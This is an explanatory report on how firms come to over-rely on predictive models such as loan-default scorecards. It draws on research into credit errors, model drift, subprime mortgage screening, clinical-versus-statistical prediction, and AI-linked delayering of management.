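# Over-reliance on predictive models in organisations: how firms lose the expertise that catches model failures

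## What is a predictive model, and how does a firm come to rely on it too much?

A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning system that estimates an unknown quantity from data, such as the price a house will fetch or the chance that a borrower will stop paying. Firms use these estimates to make many decisions, often without anyone looking at the individual case. Over-reliance means depending on a model more than is justified by its accuracy and the firm's ability to notice its errors, so a model that is safe in one firm can be dangerous in another that is less able to notice when it is wrong.

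US bank supervisors use a similar definition. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) limits the term "model" to complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

### A lender's default model

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how a company that lends money to car buyers in the United States handles an application. The car dealer sends the customer's details to several lenders electronically. Each lender obtains a credit report from one of three national bureaus, usually with a FICO score, a standard number summarising the applicant's credit history. A scorecard, typically built by a specialist scoring company, then rates the applicant's credit risk.

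Software combines these scores with other facts, including the size of the loan relative to the car's value and the monthly payment relative to income. It then approves the application, rejects it, or refers it to a credit analyst. It refers applications when the terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval or when the data conflict, such as when a Social Security number does not match an address. The analyst does not see all the factors behind the automated recommendation and judges the application independently.

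The scorecard itself condenses past loans. Its developers take loans that have already ended well or badly, record what the lender knew about each borrower on the day of application, and fit a formula linking the two. A common form is logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of default, each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b is a weight that the developers estimate from the old loans. The formula is useful only to the extent that new applicants behave like earlier ones with the same values of x.

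### Four ways the model fails

A sound formula gives a bad answer when the numbers going into it are wrong. Between 17 March and 6 April 2022, the credit bureau Equifax sent lenders inaccurate scores. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2025), attributed them to a coding error that put "test code" into a live scoring server. The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million for this and for failings in how it handled consumers' disputes. Equifax (2022) estimated that fewer than 300,000 people's scores moved by 25 points or more, and thought that only a small number might have received a different credit decision. Some lenders had used the data to build their own scores, so the error also affected models that Equifax did not run.

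Drift is a change in the world or the data that makes a model less accurate than when its developers tested it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, government payments and pauses on debt repayment raised many Americans' credit scores. The bureaus calculated those scores correctly, but borrowers with a given score were now weaker than those who had the same score before. Lenders can also cause drift. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* describes research by Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig on US mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they had less reason to gather soft information (knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data). Default models did not account for this change, which shifted the link between the recorded data and default.

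Some applicants are unlike anyone in the training data, even in a stable economy. A scorecard built on salaried employees will still return a number for a self-employed taxi driver, without any sign that the number is a guess. In March 2020 almost every small business in America became unlike those in the training data. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) studied online small-business lenders whose models used only hard, verifiable data. Demand for loans doubled, but supply collapsed as most lenders cut back sharply or stopped lending. Ben-David and colleagues think this was probably because the models had become unreliable. If so, these lenders recognised the danger but had no remedy except to lend less or stop.

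The last kind of failure can occur even when the estimate is accurate. A lender cares about profit, but a default model predicts only default. Suppose a lender makes two one-year loans of $10,000 and loses half the principal and all the interest on any default. A borrower with a 2 per cent chance of default who pays 5 per cent interest brings in $390 on average, before the cost of funds. A borrower with a 5 per cent chance of default who pays 15 per cent brings in $1,175. A firm that ranked customers by default risk alone would pursue the less profitable borrower. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lending platform, therefore measures profit by the internal rate of return, the yearly return implied by a loan's cash flows, and treats default rates separately. The Federal Reserve says more generally that even an accurate, well-built model carries high risk if a bank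 misapplies it.

### Why some failures stay silent

A silent failure raises no alarm, so the system appears to work normally. In lending, failures are silent mainly because loans take time to default. Across Khoei's full sample of car loans, 1.2 per cent defaulted within a year and 4.7 per cent within three years, so about three-quarters of the three-year defaults came after the first year. A lender whose model went wrong in April would see little of the damage by the end of December.

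Other errors never show up. If the model rejects someone who would have repaid, there is no repayment record to show that the decision was wrong. For this reason, *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020), which compares machine and human decisions on a peer-to-peer lending site, could assess only the loan requests with known outcomes. Wrong inputs can be just as hard to see, because a credit score that is off by 25 points looks like any other score. Fortune (2022) reported the Equifax error in early August, almost four months after the company had fixed it.

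Sandberg (2015) argues in *All models are wrong, some are useful* that slow feedback also affects the people who use the model, because they cannot learn which of their habits are sound. A successful career in predicting risk may, on this account, reflect only luck in avoiding rare disasters.

Khoei's results give some idea of how much automated lending decisions can increase defaults. The study compares loans just above and just below the credit scores at which two lenders, Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services, began to automate more of their decisions. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. Afterwards, the automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months and 14.3 points more likely within 36 months. The direction of this effect is more credible than its size, which is hard to accept when the average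 default rates in that sample were 0.3 and 2.7 per cent. Crossing a threshold changed the chance of automation by only about 8 points, so the method scales up small differences in default rates.

The same paper also compares fully automated lenders with those that used human underwriters as well. Defaults at the automated lenders rose by an extra 1.2 points at 12 months, 1.9 at 24 and 2.6 at 36. Increases of this size are more believable, although the two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways. The gap around the thresholds later narrowed, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models with new repayment data.

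### Why firms adopt models anyway

The case for statistical prediction is strong, and *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces it to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess simply counted how many of 21 background factors were favourable in each case, while three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

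In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl, later co-author of that review, gathered about 20 such comparisons in a book. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in essentially all of them, even though the experts often had extra information. The book alarmed clinicians and led to decades of further testing. In 1996 Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies, mostly of health and human behaviour. The statistical method was clearly ahead in 64, the two were about level in another 64, and the experts were clearly ahead in 8. A clear lead meant, roughly, that one method was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The eight exceptions had no evident feature in common. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of the statistical methods at about 10 per cent.

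*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) studied 140,000 car-loan applications randomly assigned to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and defaulted 6.8 per cent less often. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on riskier and more complicated ones. Khoei found that the pandemic's damage was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes and low credit scores. The algorithm may therefore have its largest advantage in normal times among the same borrowers for whom it is least reliable in a crisis.

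This research compares people's predictions with a formula's, but does not test people whose job is to catch the formula's mistakes. The 1996 review also left out comparisons in which the experts could decline to predict while the formula had to rate everyone. Leaving these out was fair, because the experts could have skipped the hard cases. In a firm, though, recognising that a case is too unusual to score is a large part of a reviewer's job.

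### Justified reliance and over-reliance

Given that record, a lender that uses a model to decide most applications may well be right. Whether it relies on the model too much also depends on what happens when the model is wrong. Two lenders might use the same scorecard, with equal accuracy. One has analysts re-examine a random sample of approvals each month and watches for missed first payments. The other looks only at total lending volume, so it has no good way of learning when the scorecard stops being accurate.

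It is hard for a firm to quickly develop the ability to respond when a model fails. When the pandemic arrived, lenders with human underwriters moved only 2.6 per cent of their loans from automated to manual review. Their staff were already at capacity, and new underwriters take a long time to train. Khoei notes that the fully automated lenders had no manual operation to move loans to.

An override is a decision to depart from a model's recommendation in a particular case. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) found that bank managers' final ratings of commercial loans differed substantially from the scorecard's. Some of the changes reflected knowledge of the borrower's industry, and some were idiosyncratic. Automation bias, by contrast, is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss problems it fails to flag.

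The Federal Reserve uses "effective challenge" to mean critical analysis of the model itself by objective experts who understand it, are independent enough to criticise it, and have enough influence to get it changed. An analyst who overrides twenty bad scores helps twenty applicants, but the scorecard stays the same until someone with influence acts on the pattern of errors.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) introduces the term "verification capacity" for the ability of an organisation's people to detect a specified kind of error without the automated check they normally use. A headcount does not measure this ability, because a lender may employ fifty reviewers who work well with the software but could not spot an inflated income without it.

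### The account that needs testing

People who worry about over-reliance usually describe a gradual decline. A firm adopts a model that works well, then employs fewer experts or gives them less practice. The checks those experts carried out, often informally, disappear. When the model fails, the firm finds out late and loses more. Researchers on automation have long discussed this problem, including Lisanne Bainbridge in a well-known 1983 paper. Supporters of automated lending have acknowledged the risk too. In slides for a 2021 conference, Jansen and colleagues noted that complete automation of underwriting "risks the loss of human expertise".

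Each step in this chain needs its own evidence, because one may not lead to the next. A lender that automates may keep its underwriters and give them the difficult cases. If it lets them go, a second model or a good monitoring system might do their work, and little is lost if their overrides were mostly noise. A firm without internal checks may still hear of a problem quickly from customers or auditors. Late discovery can also have nothing to do with staffing, since defaults take years to appear.

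Khoei's study is good evidence that lenders with human underwriters came through a shock better. But the share of automated loans hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, so the study compares firms with different long-standing arrangements and does not show any lender losing expertise after adopting a model. Gan and Gan reviewed evidence from medicine and aviation and likewise concluded that none of it isolates the effect of reduced practice on people's ability to detect errors independently.

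### Predictive models and generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, images or computer code, and agentic systems carry out tasks in several steps. The Federal Reserve's guidance excludes both as novel and rapidly evolving, but covers traditional statistical models and other AI models. A loan-default model gives one number about one event, and the lender eventually learns whether an approved borrower repaid. A generated program is harder to check because it can be wrong in many places at once, and no single later event settles whether it was right.

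Recent writing on lost expertise often fails to distinguish between the two. Rohde's *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes a chain much like the one above: AI output looks like a substitute for skilled work, managers conclude that it is one and reduce staffing, and hidden costs build up until the organisation becomes fragile. The paper synthesises other research and presents no new data, and its technical evidence comes mostly from AI coding assistants. Gan and Gan also draw on coding tools, along with cockpit automation and software that helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy. The colonoscopy software is the most similar of these to a lender's scorecard. Findings about programmers who use AI assistants apply to loan officers only by analogy.

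## What did experienced staff notice that the models did not?

Staff who work alongside a predictive model often check it in ways their job descriptions don't mention. Some notice implausible inputs. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) gives the example of a lender who finds out that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house. Others know facts that are missing from the data, such as that a borrower is likely to lose their job. Staff also explain a model's output to the people who have to act on it, as a group of nurses did at Duke University's hospital. They can also warn their managers when the output stops making sense, although salespeople at one telecommunications company chose not to.

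Most research on these checks relies on interviews and on watching people work. These methods provide good evidence of what staff did, but they seldom show how many errors staff stopped, because nobody records bad decisions that didn't happen. Researchers can count the errors staff catch by planting some in an experiment, though the conditions are artificial.

### Loan consultants at a German bank

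In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) studied a large German banking group that they call Main Finance. Its loan consultants used to decide on personal loans themselves. The bank's software supplier first gave them a tool whose recommendations they could change or ignore. Since 2017 the supplier's latest system, CleverLoan, has made the whole decision on loans of up to $100,000. Consultants type the customer's details into fixed fields, with no room for anything else, and pass on the decision. They cannot overrule it and do not know how CleverLoan reached it, but according to the University of Passau they must still justify it to the customer.

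During 2019 the researchers interviewed 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the supplier. The researchers illustrate the change with an imaginary customer, Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. His consultant, Sarah, has known him for years. Under the old system, she sees from his bank statements that he is sometimes overdrawn and owes money to another bank, but she approves the loan anyway. CleverLoan rejects the same application within minutes because Tim already has too much debt.

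The example also shows why local knowledge is hard to assess. Sarah may know that Tim always pays in the end, or she may be doing a friend a favour, and the file would look the same in both cases. Freedom to act on local knowledge would also let a consultant reject a good applicant out of prejudice and say the decision was based on experience.

Main Finance blamed high default rates on its consultants' assessments, which it considered inconsistent and subjective, and reported that defaults fell and profits rose after CleverLoan arrived. Rajan and colleagues cite a similar finding from research on subprime car loans, where dealerships became more profitable when the lender made better use of recorded data. However, the bank's result is less clear than it looks, because Strich and colleagues give no default figures, and a lender can always reduce defaults by refusing more people, including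 some who would have repaid.

CleverLoan also found a pattern without a consultant's help. After many refugees arrived in Germany in 2015, repayment data indicated that recent arrivals were more likely to default. The supplier's board approved a rule that made CleverLoan refuse anyone who had lived in the country for less than six months. An individual consultant, who sees only a few such customers, might have taken much longer to spot the pattern. But a consultant could have made an exception for a newcomer with a permanent contract and good savings, which the rule did not allow.

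The bank kept its experienced consultants, who were in short supply, and moved front-desk staff into the same job, which they could now do after a short training course. The newcomers mostly liked the work. One said that with the system deciding, "you can't actually make mistakes". The veterans felt they had become data-entry assistants. Mayer has since seen similar changes in radiology and recruiting, and told LMU Munich, in *How AI is changing occupational roles, skills, and career paths*, that new technology usually changes experts' roles and skills without replacing the experts.

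A bank in this position still employs people who might recognise a bad approval, but it gives them no way to act on it. Newer staff have never had to judge a loan, so they are less likely to recognise a bad approval. It is not known whether any went through at Main Finance.

### Nurses and the Sepsis Watch model

At Duke, the problem was getting people to act on a model's output at all. A team there built Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning to estimate a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often find hard to diagnose. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*, rapid response nurses began working with the system on 5 November 2018. When the model flagged a patient in the emergency department, the nurses passed the warning to a doctor.

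The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish followed the project as it developed. Elish (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation, and the full study with Elizabeth Anne Watkins lasted two years. Elish and Watkins found in *Repairing Innovation* that the tool disrupted relations between doctors and nurses, and that the nurses did most of the work of repairing them. The nurses had to think about how to present a risk score to a doctor who outranked them and had not asked for it.

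Doctors were sometimes indifferent or suspicious, and wanted to know why the model had flagged a particular patient. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, recalled in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Because the nurses could not explain the score, they worked on how they delivered it, developing new routines for raising alerts. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* reports that they also used their knowledge of the team's schedules.

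After the launch, staff more often completed the bundle of steps that US health authorities specify for treating sepsis. Health Data Management, in *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, reported that compliance rose from an average of 28 per cent between 2016 and the third quarter of 2018 to 63 per cent over the next two quarters. The model, the new procedures and the nurses' efforts all began at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also doesn't show whether more patients survived.

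Nurses seem to have been essential to the use of Sepsis Watch, which is often cited as proof that models need skilled people around them. Their achievement was getting doctors to take the alerts seriously, which is different from catching alerts that were wrong. A nurse who is good at persuading doctors will also persuade them to act on a false alarm, unless she can tell it is false.

### Warnings that never reached management

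*Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) describes account managers at a telecommunications company who knew their customers through personal contact and long relationships. Data specialists introduced an algorithm that made predictions about customers from large datasets. The account managers had doubts about the change and disliked it, but they did not object openly. They pretended to go along with it while trying to carry on as before.

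The account managers' pretence of cooperating backfired. It made it easier for the specialists to present only the good side of the technology, and this promotion encouraged the account managers to keep pretending. After several rounds, the company adopted the technology in full. Selling was now based on predictions instead of personal knowledge of customers, which had been the core of the account managers' job.

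Pachidi and colleagues studied whose knowledge carried authority, not whose was more accurate. The account managers may have been wrong about the algorithm. Even so, an open complaint would have given the company something to investigate, such as a list of customers for whom the algorithm's predictions had been wrong. Senior managers could easily have mistaken the account managers' silence for agreement.

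Middle managers would normally carry such a complaint upward, but there is little direct evidence of how well they do it. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI job cuts risk weakening business judgement*, the management scholar Lynn Gribble draws on her research into the job cuts of the 1980s and 1990s to argue that firms which shed experienced managers lose their sense of when to depart from procedure. They may also lose the reasons for a procedure if nobody wrote them down. In her hypothetical example, a lender checks three things on every loan it is about to refuse, which might leave it with 5 per cent more customers or 5 per cent fewer. Gribble accepts that some inherited habits are bad.

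Economic theory suggests that adding managers may not produce more warnings. Rajan and colleagues cite a 2002 model by the economist Jeremy Stein, in which line managers stop gathering knowledge that they cannot convey convincingly to their superiors. They also cite studies which found that large banks, and the higher levels within a bank, put more weight on financial statements when they approve loans. A warning can therefore get lost at each level of management, and a firm with fewer levels might hear more from its front line.

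### When mortgage lenders stopped asking

The best estimate of what this kind of knowledge is worth comes from US subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. The soft information Rajan and colleagues have in mind includes the borrower's job prospects, income the borrower cannot document, and doubts about an appraisal. It costs money to collect because a loan officer has to interview the borrower or go through the file.

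A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to pay this cost, at least when the credit score and other hard data leave room for doubt. But the share of subprime loans that lenders sold to investors rose from an average of about 35 per cent in 1997–2000 to about 70 per cent from 2001. Investors see the hard data and the interest rate, but they cannot check the loan officer's impressions. If they paid more because they trusted lenders to screen out bad borrowers, a lender could lend without screening and sell all its loans at the higher price. Investors foresee this, so they pay a price that assumes no screening. Once a lender sells enough of its loans, it gains nothing by screening and stops.

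A default model fitted to loans that officers have screened can underestimate risk once the screening stops. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and the same deposit. Eighty of them have a 5 per cent chance of default and 20 have a 40 per cent chance, but the hard data is the same for both groups. A loan officer who asks the right questions turns away 15 of the risky 20. The lender makes 85 loans and can expect six defaults, four from the safe group and two from the risky one, or about 7 per cent. A model fitted to these loans will therefore predict a 7 per cent risk for anyone with this score and deposit. If the lender stops asking questions and accepts all 100 applicants, it can expect 12 defaults, but the model will still predict 7 per cent because none of its inputs has changed.

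In general, for borrowers with hard data x:

default rate(x) = s(x) · d_risky + (1 − s(x)) · d_safe

Here s(x) is the share of risky borrowers among those who receive loans, and the two d terms are the default rates of the risky and safe groups. The model's developers estimate the left-hand side from old loans. Screening keeps s(x) low, so the default rate rises when screening stops, even though x has not changed.

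The loan officers in this example make the model accurate by deciding which loans enter the data, even though they never look at its output. If a firm tests a model on past decisions to find out whether it still needs its staff, the model will look good partly because of the staff's work, and the test cannot show how the model would perform without them.

To see whether this had happened in the mortgage market, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic model to 267,511 subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000. Its inputs included the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, the interest rate and the type of loan. They then used the model, unchanged, to predict how many later loans would default within two years. The predictions below are the actual default rates minus the average errors the researchers report.

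| Year of loan | Actual defaults (%) | Predicted defaults (%) | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 13.9 | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 21.1 | 6.4 | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 33.2 | 7.7 | 25.5 |

The model missed a quarter of the defaults on loans made in 2001 and more than three-quarters of those on loans made in 2006. The defaults it predicted fell by over a third between those years, while actual defaults doubled. Average credit scores rose over the same period, so borrowers looked safer on that measure. Standard & Poor's, a rating agency that used a similar model, raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 per cent in November 2007, after lenders had made all the loans in the table.

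### How much of the error was missing soft information?

Nobody can observe soft information directly, so Rajan and colleagues inferred its loss from other evidence, including interest rates. The credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value explained about 3 per cent of the variation in borrowers' rates in 1997 and about half in 2006. Lenders had evidently stopped taking other factors into account. The rise in defaults suggests that at least some of these were useful and not just whims.

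The errors were also larger for borrowers with low credit scores and for those who supplied few documents, the cases where a loan officer's questions should matter most. Even when the researchers refitted the model each year to include newer loans, it underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 20.1 points for borrowers with few documents, against 9.8 for those with full documentation. The two groups lived in much the same areas, so falling house prices alone do not easily explain the gap. For low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before loan sales rose sharply, the model was off by only about one point.

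House prices still explain much of the model's error for 2005 and 2006 loans. Refitting the model each year cut the overall error for 2006 loans from 25.5 points to 15.1, and adding the actual change in house prices over the next two years cut it to 6.1. For 2005 loans, the error fell from 14.7 points to 8.3 and then to 4.9. Rajan and colleagues stress that about half of the refitted model's error remains after the house-price adjustment, but for 2006 loans the remaining error is only about a quarter of the original 25.5 points. That quarter may understate the harm from lost screening, because refitting the model on recent loans had already accounted for some of that harm.

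The 2004 figure is easier to interpret because national house prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, so a general fall in prices cannot explain defaults within two years on loans made in 2004. The original model missed 7.8 percentage points of the 13.9 per cent default rate on those loans, or more than half. This is the strongest result in the study, although the two periods it compares also differed in other ways.

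Some of the lost information may not have been soft. The published version of *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) describes lenders as ignoring whatever they did not have to report to investors, which could include facts that were easy to write down. A better form might have preserved those facts without an experienced loan officer.

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) presents a more serious challenge. The researchers fitted models to US mortgages from each year between 2004 and 2016 and used each model to predict defaults in all the other years. Private firms largely stopped packaging mortgages into securities around 2008, leaving that business mostly to government-backed bodies, but the models kept failing, sometimes predicting too many defaults and sometimes too few. A model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults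 on 2015 house purchases by 42 per cent, even when the researchers gave it the later figures for house prices, interest rates and unemployment. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, usually did worse than logistic regression.

Kiefer and Mayock think the main cause is that the link between a borrower's data and later misfortunes, such as losing a job, changes with the economy. If so, a model can fail in a new period even if lenders screen the same way. The earlier explanation could still hold, because lenders were selling most of their mortgages in 2019, mainly through government-backed channels, and so still had some incentive to skimp on screening. Lenders also became much stricter after the crisis, which would make an older model overpredict defaults. But Kiefer and Mayock's results do mean that only part of a model's error in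 a new period can be used to measure the value of lost staff knowledge.

They also suggest a limit to what staff could have noticed. A model fitted to 2006 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 house purchases by 37 per cent. When the researchers gave it the actual house prices, interest rates and unemployment for the following two years, the shortfall shrank to 12 per cent. A good loan officer in 2007 might have known that a customer's job was insecure or an appraisal too high, but would have had no special knowledge of where the national economy was heading.

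## Do firms that adopt predictive models cut managers and experts?

US companies that invested heavily in predictive AI during the 2010s ended up with slightly smaller shares of managers than comparable companies that did not. They were also growing, so many of them may not have cut any managers. There is less evidence on experts such as underwriters and appraisers, because the main studies group employees by rank rather than expertise.

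### Companies that hired AI specialists

In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) followed 1,218 US public companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. Their data end before businesses widely used generative AI, so their results are more relevant to predictive models than most recent writing about AI and jobs.

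The researchers measured AI investment by counting the people who know how to build AI. They began with about 180 million online job adverts and gave each skill a score:

AI score of a skill = (adverts that require the skill and also ask for AI) / (all adverts that require the skill)

Here "AI" includes machine learning, computer vision and language processing. Recurrent neural networks, a type of machine-learning model, scored 0.965, and Microsoft Office scored 0.003. The researchers then searched résumés for the 67 highest-scoring terms. They counted an employee as an AI worker if one of these terms appeared in the employee's job title, job description, or recent patents, publications or awards. They measured a firm's AI investment by the rise in AI workers as a share of its US staff.

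The résumés also gave each person's rank. The table below compares the average change in each rank's share of staff with the extra change at firms whose AI investment grew by one standard deviation more. One standard deviation is only a quarter of a percentage point of staff, or 25 more AI workers in a firm of 10,000.

| Rank | Share of staff (%) | Average change, 2010–2018 (percentage points) | Extra change with more AI investment (percentage points) |
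|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level staff and others who manage nobody | nearly 70 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| Team leads and middle managers | 20 | +4.3 | −0.8 |
| Department heads and executives | 11 | −4.5 | −0.8 |

The paper's regression results show that the declines are in percentage points, so a fall of 0.8 would reduce a 20 per cent share to 19.2 per cent. Ivanchev (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level labor and organizational dynamics*, a summary for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives the declines as 0.8 and 0.7 "percent". Taken literally, a fall of 0.8 per cent would reduce the same share to 19.84 per cent. The decline for senior staff is 0.7 points in the paper's introduction and 0.8 in its results with full controls.

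Middle managers' share of staff at the average firm rose by 4.3 percentage points over these years. At a firm with one standard deviation more AI investment, the share would still have risen, but by roughly 3.5 points. The comparison is approximate because the regressions give larger firms more weight and the averages do not.

A falling share would not prove that managers lost their jobs either. In earlier work, the same researchers found that AI-investing firms increased their total employment. A firm with 1,000 staff, including 200 middle managers, could grow to 1,042 people and keep all 200, yet their share would fall from 20 to 19.2 per cent. Each manager might then have more people to supervise and less time to look into any one decision, but the firm would not have lost their knowledge.

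Experts are hard to distinguish in these figures because the lowest rank includes both new graduates and experienced specialists who manage nobody. If a lender replaced 50 veteran underwriters with 50 trainees, the figures would not change.

Other results in the study offer some indirect evidence. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment went with a 2.9-point rise in the share of staff with science or technical degrees and a 7.3-point fall in the share without a college education. The share of finance skills among those listed in the firms' job adverts fell by 1.1 points. That category includes customer billing as well as financial analysis, so the drop may have little to do with expert judgement. Demand for legal, personnel and customer-service skills did not fall, and the firms asked for about as much work experience as before. Babina and colleagues also cite research finding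 that AI took over some of security analysts' tasks but made their soft skills more important.

### Was it AI or growth?

The results barely changed when Babina and colleagues adjusted for each firm's size, finances and location in 2010. But those adjustments do not directly account for growth after 2010. In a conference discussion of the paper, the economist John Van Reenen (2022) suggested that this growth might explain the flattening. Fast-growing firms tend to expand their lower ranks first because this is easier, and they also adopt more AI. A firm could therefore become flatter and hire AI specialists in the same years without one causing the other.

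Van Reenen proposed ways to separate the two. Researchers could check whether firms had begun to flatten before they hired AI workers. They could also look for firms that adopted AI for an unrelated reason, such as existing links with a university strong in the field.

Another of Van Reenen's criticisms, which matters more for over-reliance, is that firms buy much of their AI inside other software, such as a demand-forecasting module in a business system. They may need no AI specialists to run it. The German bank that got CleverLoan from its supplier could have automated its loan decisions without being counted in the study as an AI investor. The study is therefore most informative about firms that build their own models, and may miss many that buy a model and employ nobody who understands it.

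Van Reenen also worried that counting AI workers on one side of the comparison and all workers on the other could create a link automatically. This can explain little of the result for junior staff. Even if every AI worker were junior, a rise of 0.25 points in AI workers could directly add at most 0.25 points to the junior share, and the observed difference was 1.6 points. So few specialists also seem unlikely to have reorganised whole companies on their own. Hiring them may be a sign that a firm is modernising in many ways at once.

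### Counting layers of management

Delayering means removing levels of management so that each remaining manager supervises more people. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) measured it using the LinkedIn profiles of about 7 million employees at 3,128 US public companies between 2016 and 2023.

Companies rarely publish full organisation charts, so the researchers inferred them from job moves. If people in job A often move to job B, and people in B seldom move to A, then B probably ranks higher. If the moves don't clearly show which job ranks higher, the two probably belong to the same layer. An algorithm ranks all the connected jobs in a firm this way and groups those with similar ranks. For the investment bank Jefferies, the algorithm correctly put analysts at the bottom, followed by associates, directors and presidents.

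Ewens and Giroud then compared each firm with itself over time. When the share of a firm's job adverts seeking AI skills rose by one percentage point, its number of layers fell by about 0.6 per cent. The average firm had about ten layers, so its share of AI adverts would have to rise by some 17 points for it to lose one.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is more than half its size, so the data are compatible with no effect, and Ewens and Giroud call these tests "under-powered". Comparing each firm with itself rules out explanations based on permanent differences between firms, but the result could still reflect a new chief executive who hires AI staff and removes managers in the same year.

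One reason for the imprecision is that hierarchies seldom change. Only 18 per cent of the firms gained or lost a layer during the period, and three-quarters of the changes were increases. The average number of layers across all listed companies nevertheless fell, probably because the set of listed companies changed. That average could give the false impression that many firms had cut layers.

The revised version by Ewens and Giroud covers 3,454 firms and puts the average at six layers instead of ten, so the absolute numbers depend heavily on the data and method. It still finds that firms become flatter after adopting AI. Flatter firms also coped better with the COVID-19 shock, while firms with more layers had less volatile share prices. These results are a reason not to assume that removing managers makes a firm fragile, although they do not measure whether anyone caught a model's mistakes.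 The lenders that did better in Khoei's study had human underwriters, who may work in a tall firm or a flat one.

Economic theory gives a reason to expect firms to cut some layers of management. In one family of economic models, workers solve common problems themselves and pass unusual ones up to managers. If technology makes knowledge easier to acquire, workers can solve more problems without help, so the firm needs fewer layers. This works well if the technology also handles the unusual problems, but a predictive model is least reliable on cases unlike its training data.

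Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, explores how far the process could go if some decisions always need a person. Suppose each team member takes up 10 per cent of a manager's time, so one manager can supervise ten people. If AI removes the routine part of this work and leaves 4 per cent, the limit rises to 25. Farach's formula for the number of layers is

layers = log(number of workers) / log(people per manager), rounded up

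A workforce of 10,000 would then need three layers instead of four. The example assumes that the 6 per cent of time saved on each person had gone only to routine work. If managers used some of that time to notice odd figures or hear complaints, the firm would lose these checks too. Farach's model is not evidence about real firms, and nobody has measured how much of a manager's time goes to routine work and how much to such checks.

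### Delayering in 2025 and 2026

Firms were removing managers long before they had AI. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf (2010) used data from 1986 to 1999 and a change in trade policy to show that stronger competition led large US firms to cut positions between the chief executive and division heads. More recently, ordinary teamwork software has had a similar effect. Firms that adopted it hired fewer managers for each non-manager, according to *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*.

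Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, named Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among the companies removing layers of middle management. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, added restructurings at Meta, Citigroup, CrowdStrike and GitLab. The technology in these accounts is mostly AI agents that schedule work, track progress and write reports. Agents can replace a manager who coordinates meetings even if the company uses no predictive models, so these cases are only indirect evidence about the effects of such models.

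The most widely quoted statistic comes from a survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide by the consulting firm Korn Ferry. About 41 per cent said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year. Because this is a share of employees rather than companies, one large employer can account for many of the answers. The figure also includes layers removed for reasons unrelated to AI. Goldman reported in June 2026 that AI-driven flattening was still far from mainstream and concentrated in technology-minded companies.

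The research firm Gartner had predicted a much larger change. It expected that by the end of 2026 one organisation in five would use AI to flatten its structure and eliminate more than half of its middle-management positions, Cybersecurity Dive reported. No published count shows whether this happened, but it looks unlikely. *CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift* (Torres, 2026) describes a later Gartner survey in which only 4 per cent of technology leaders had plans to redesign jobs for a workforce of people and AI agents. Companies can cut managers without such a plan, but it would be hard to eliminate more than half of them without redesigning the remaining jobs.

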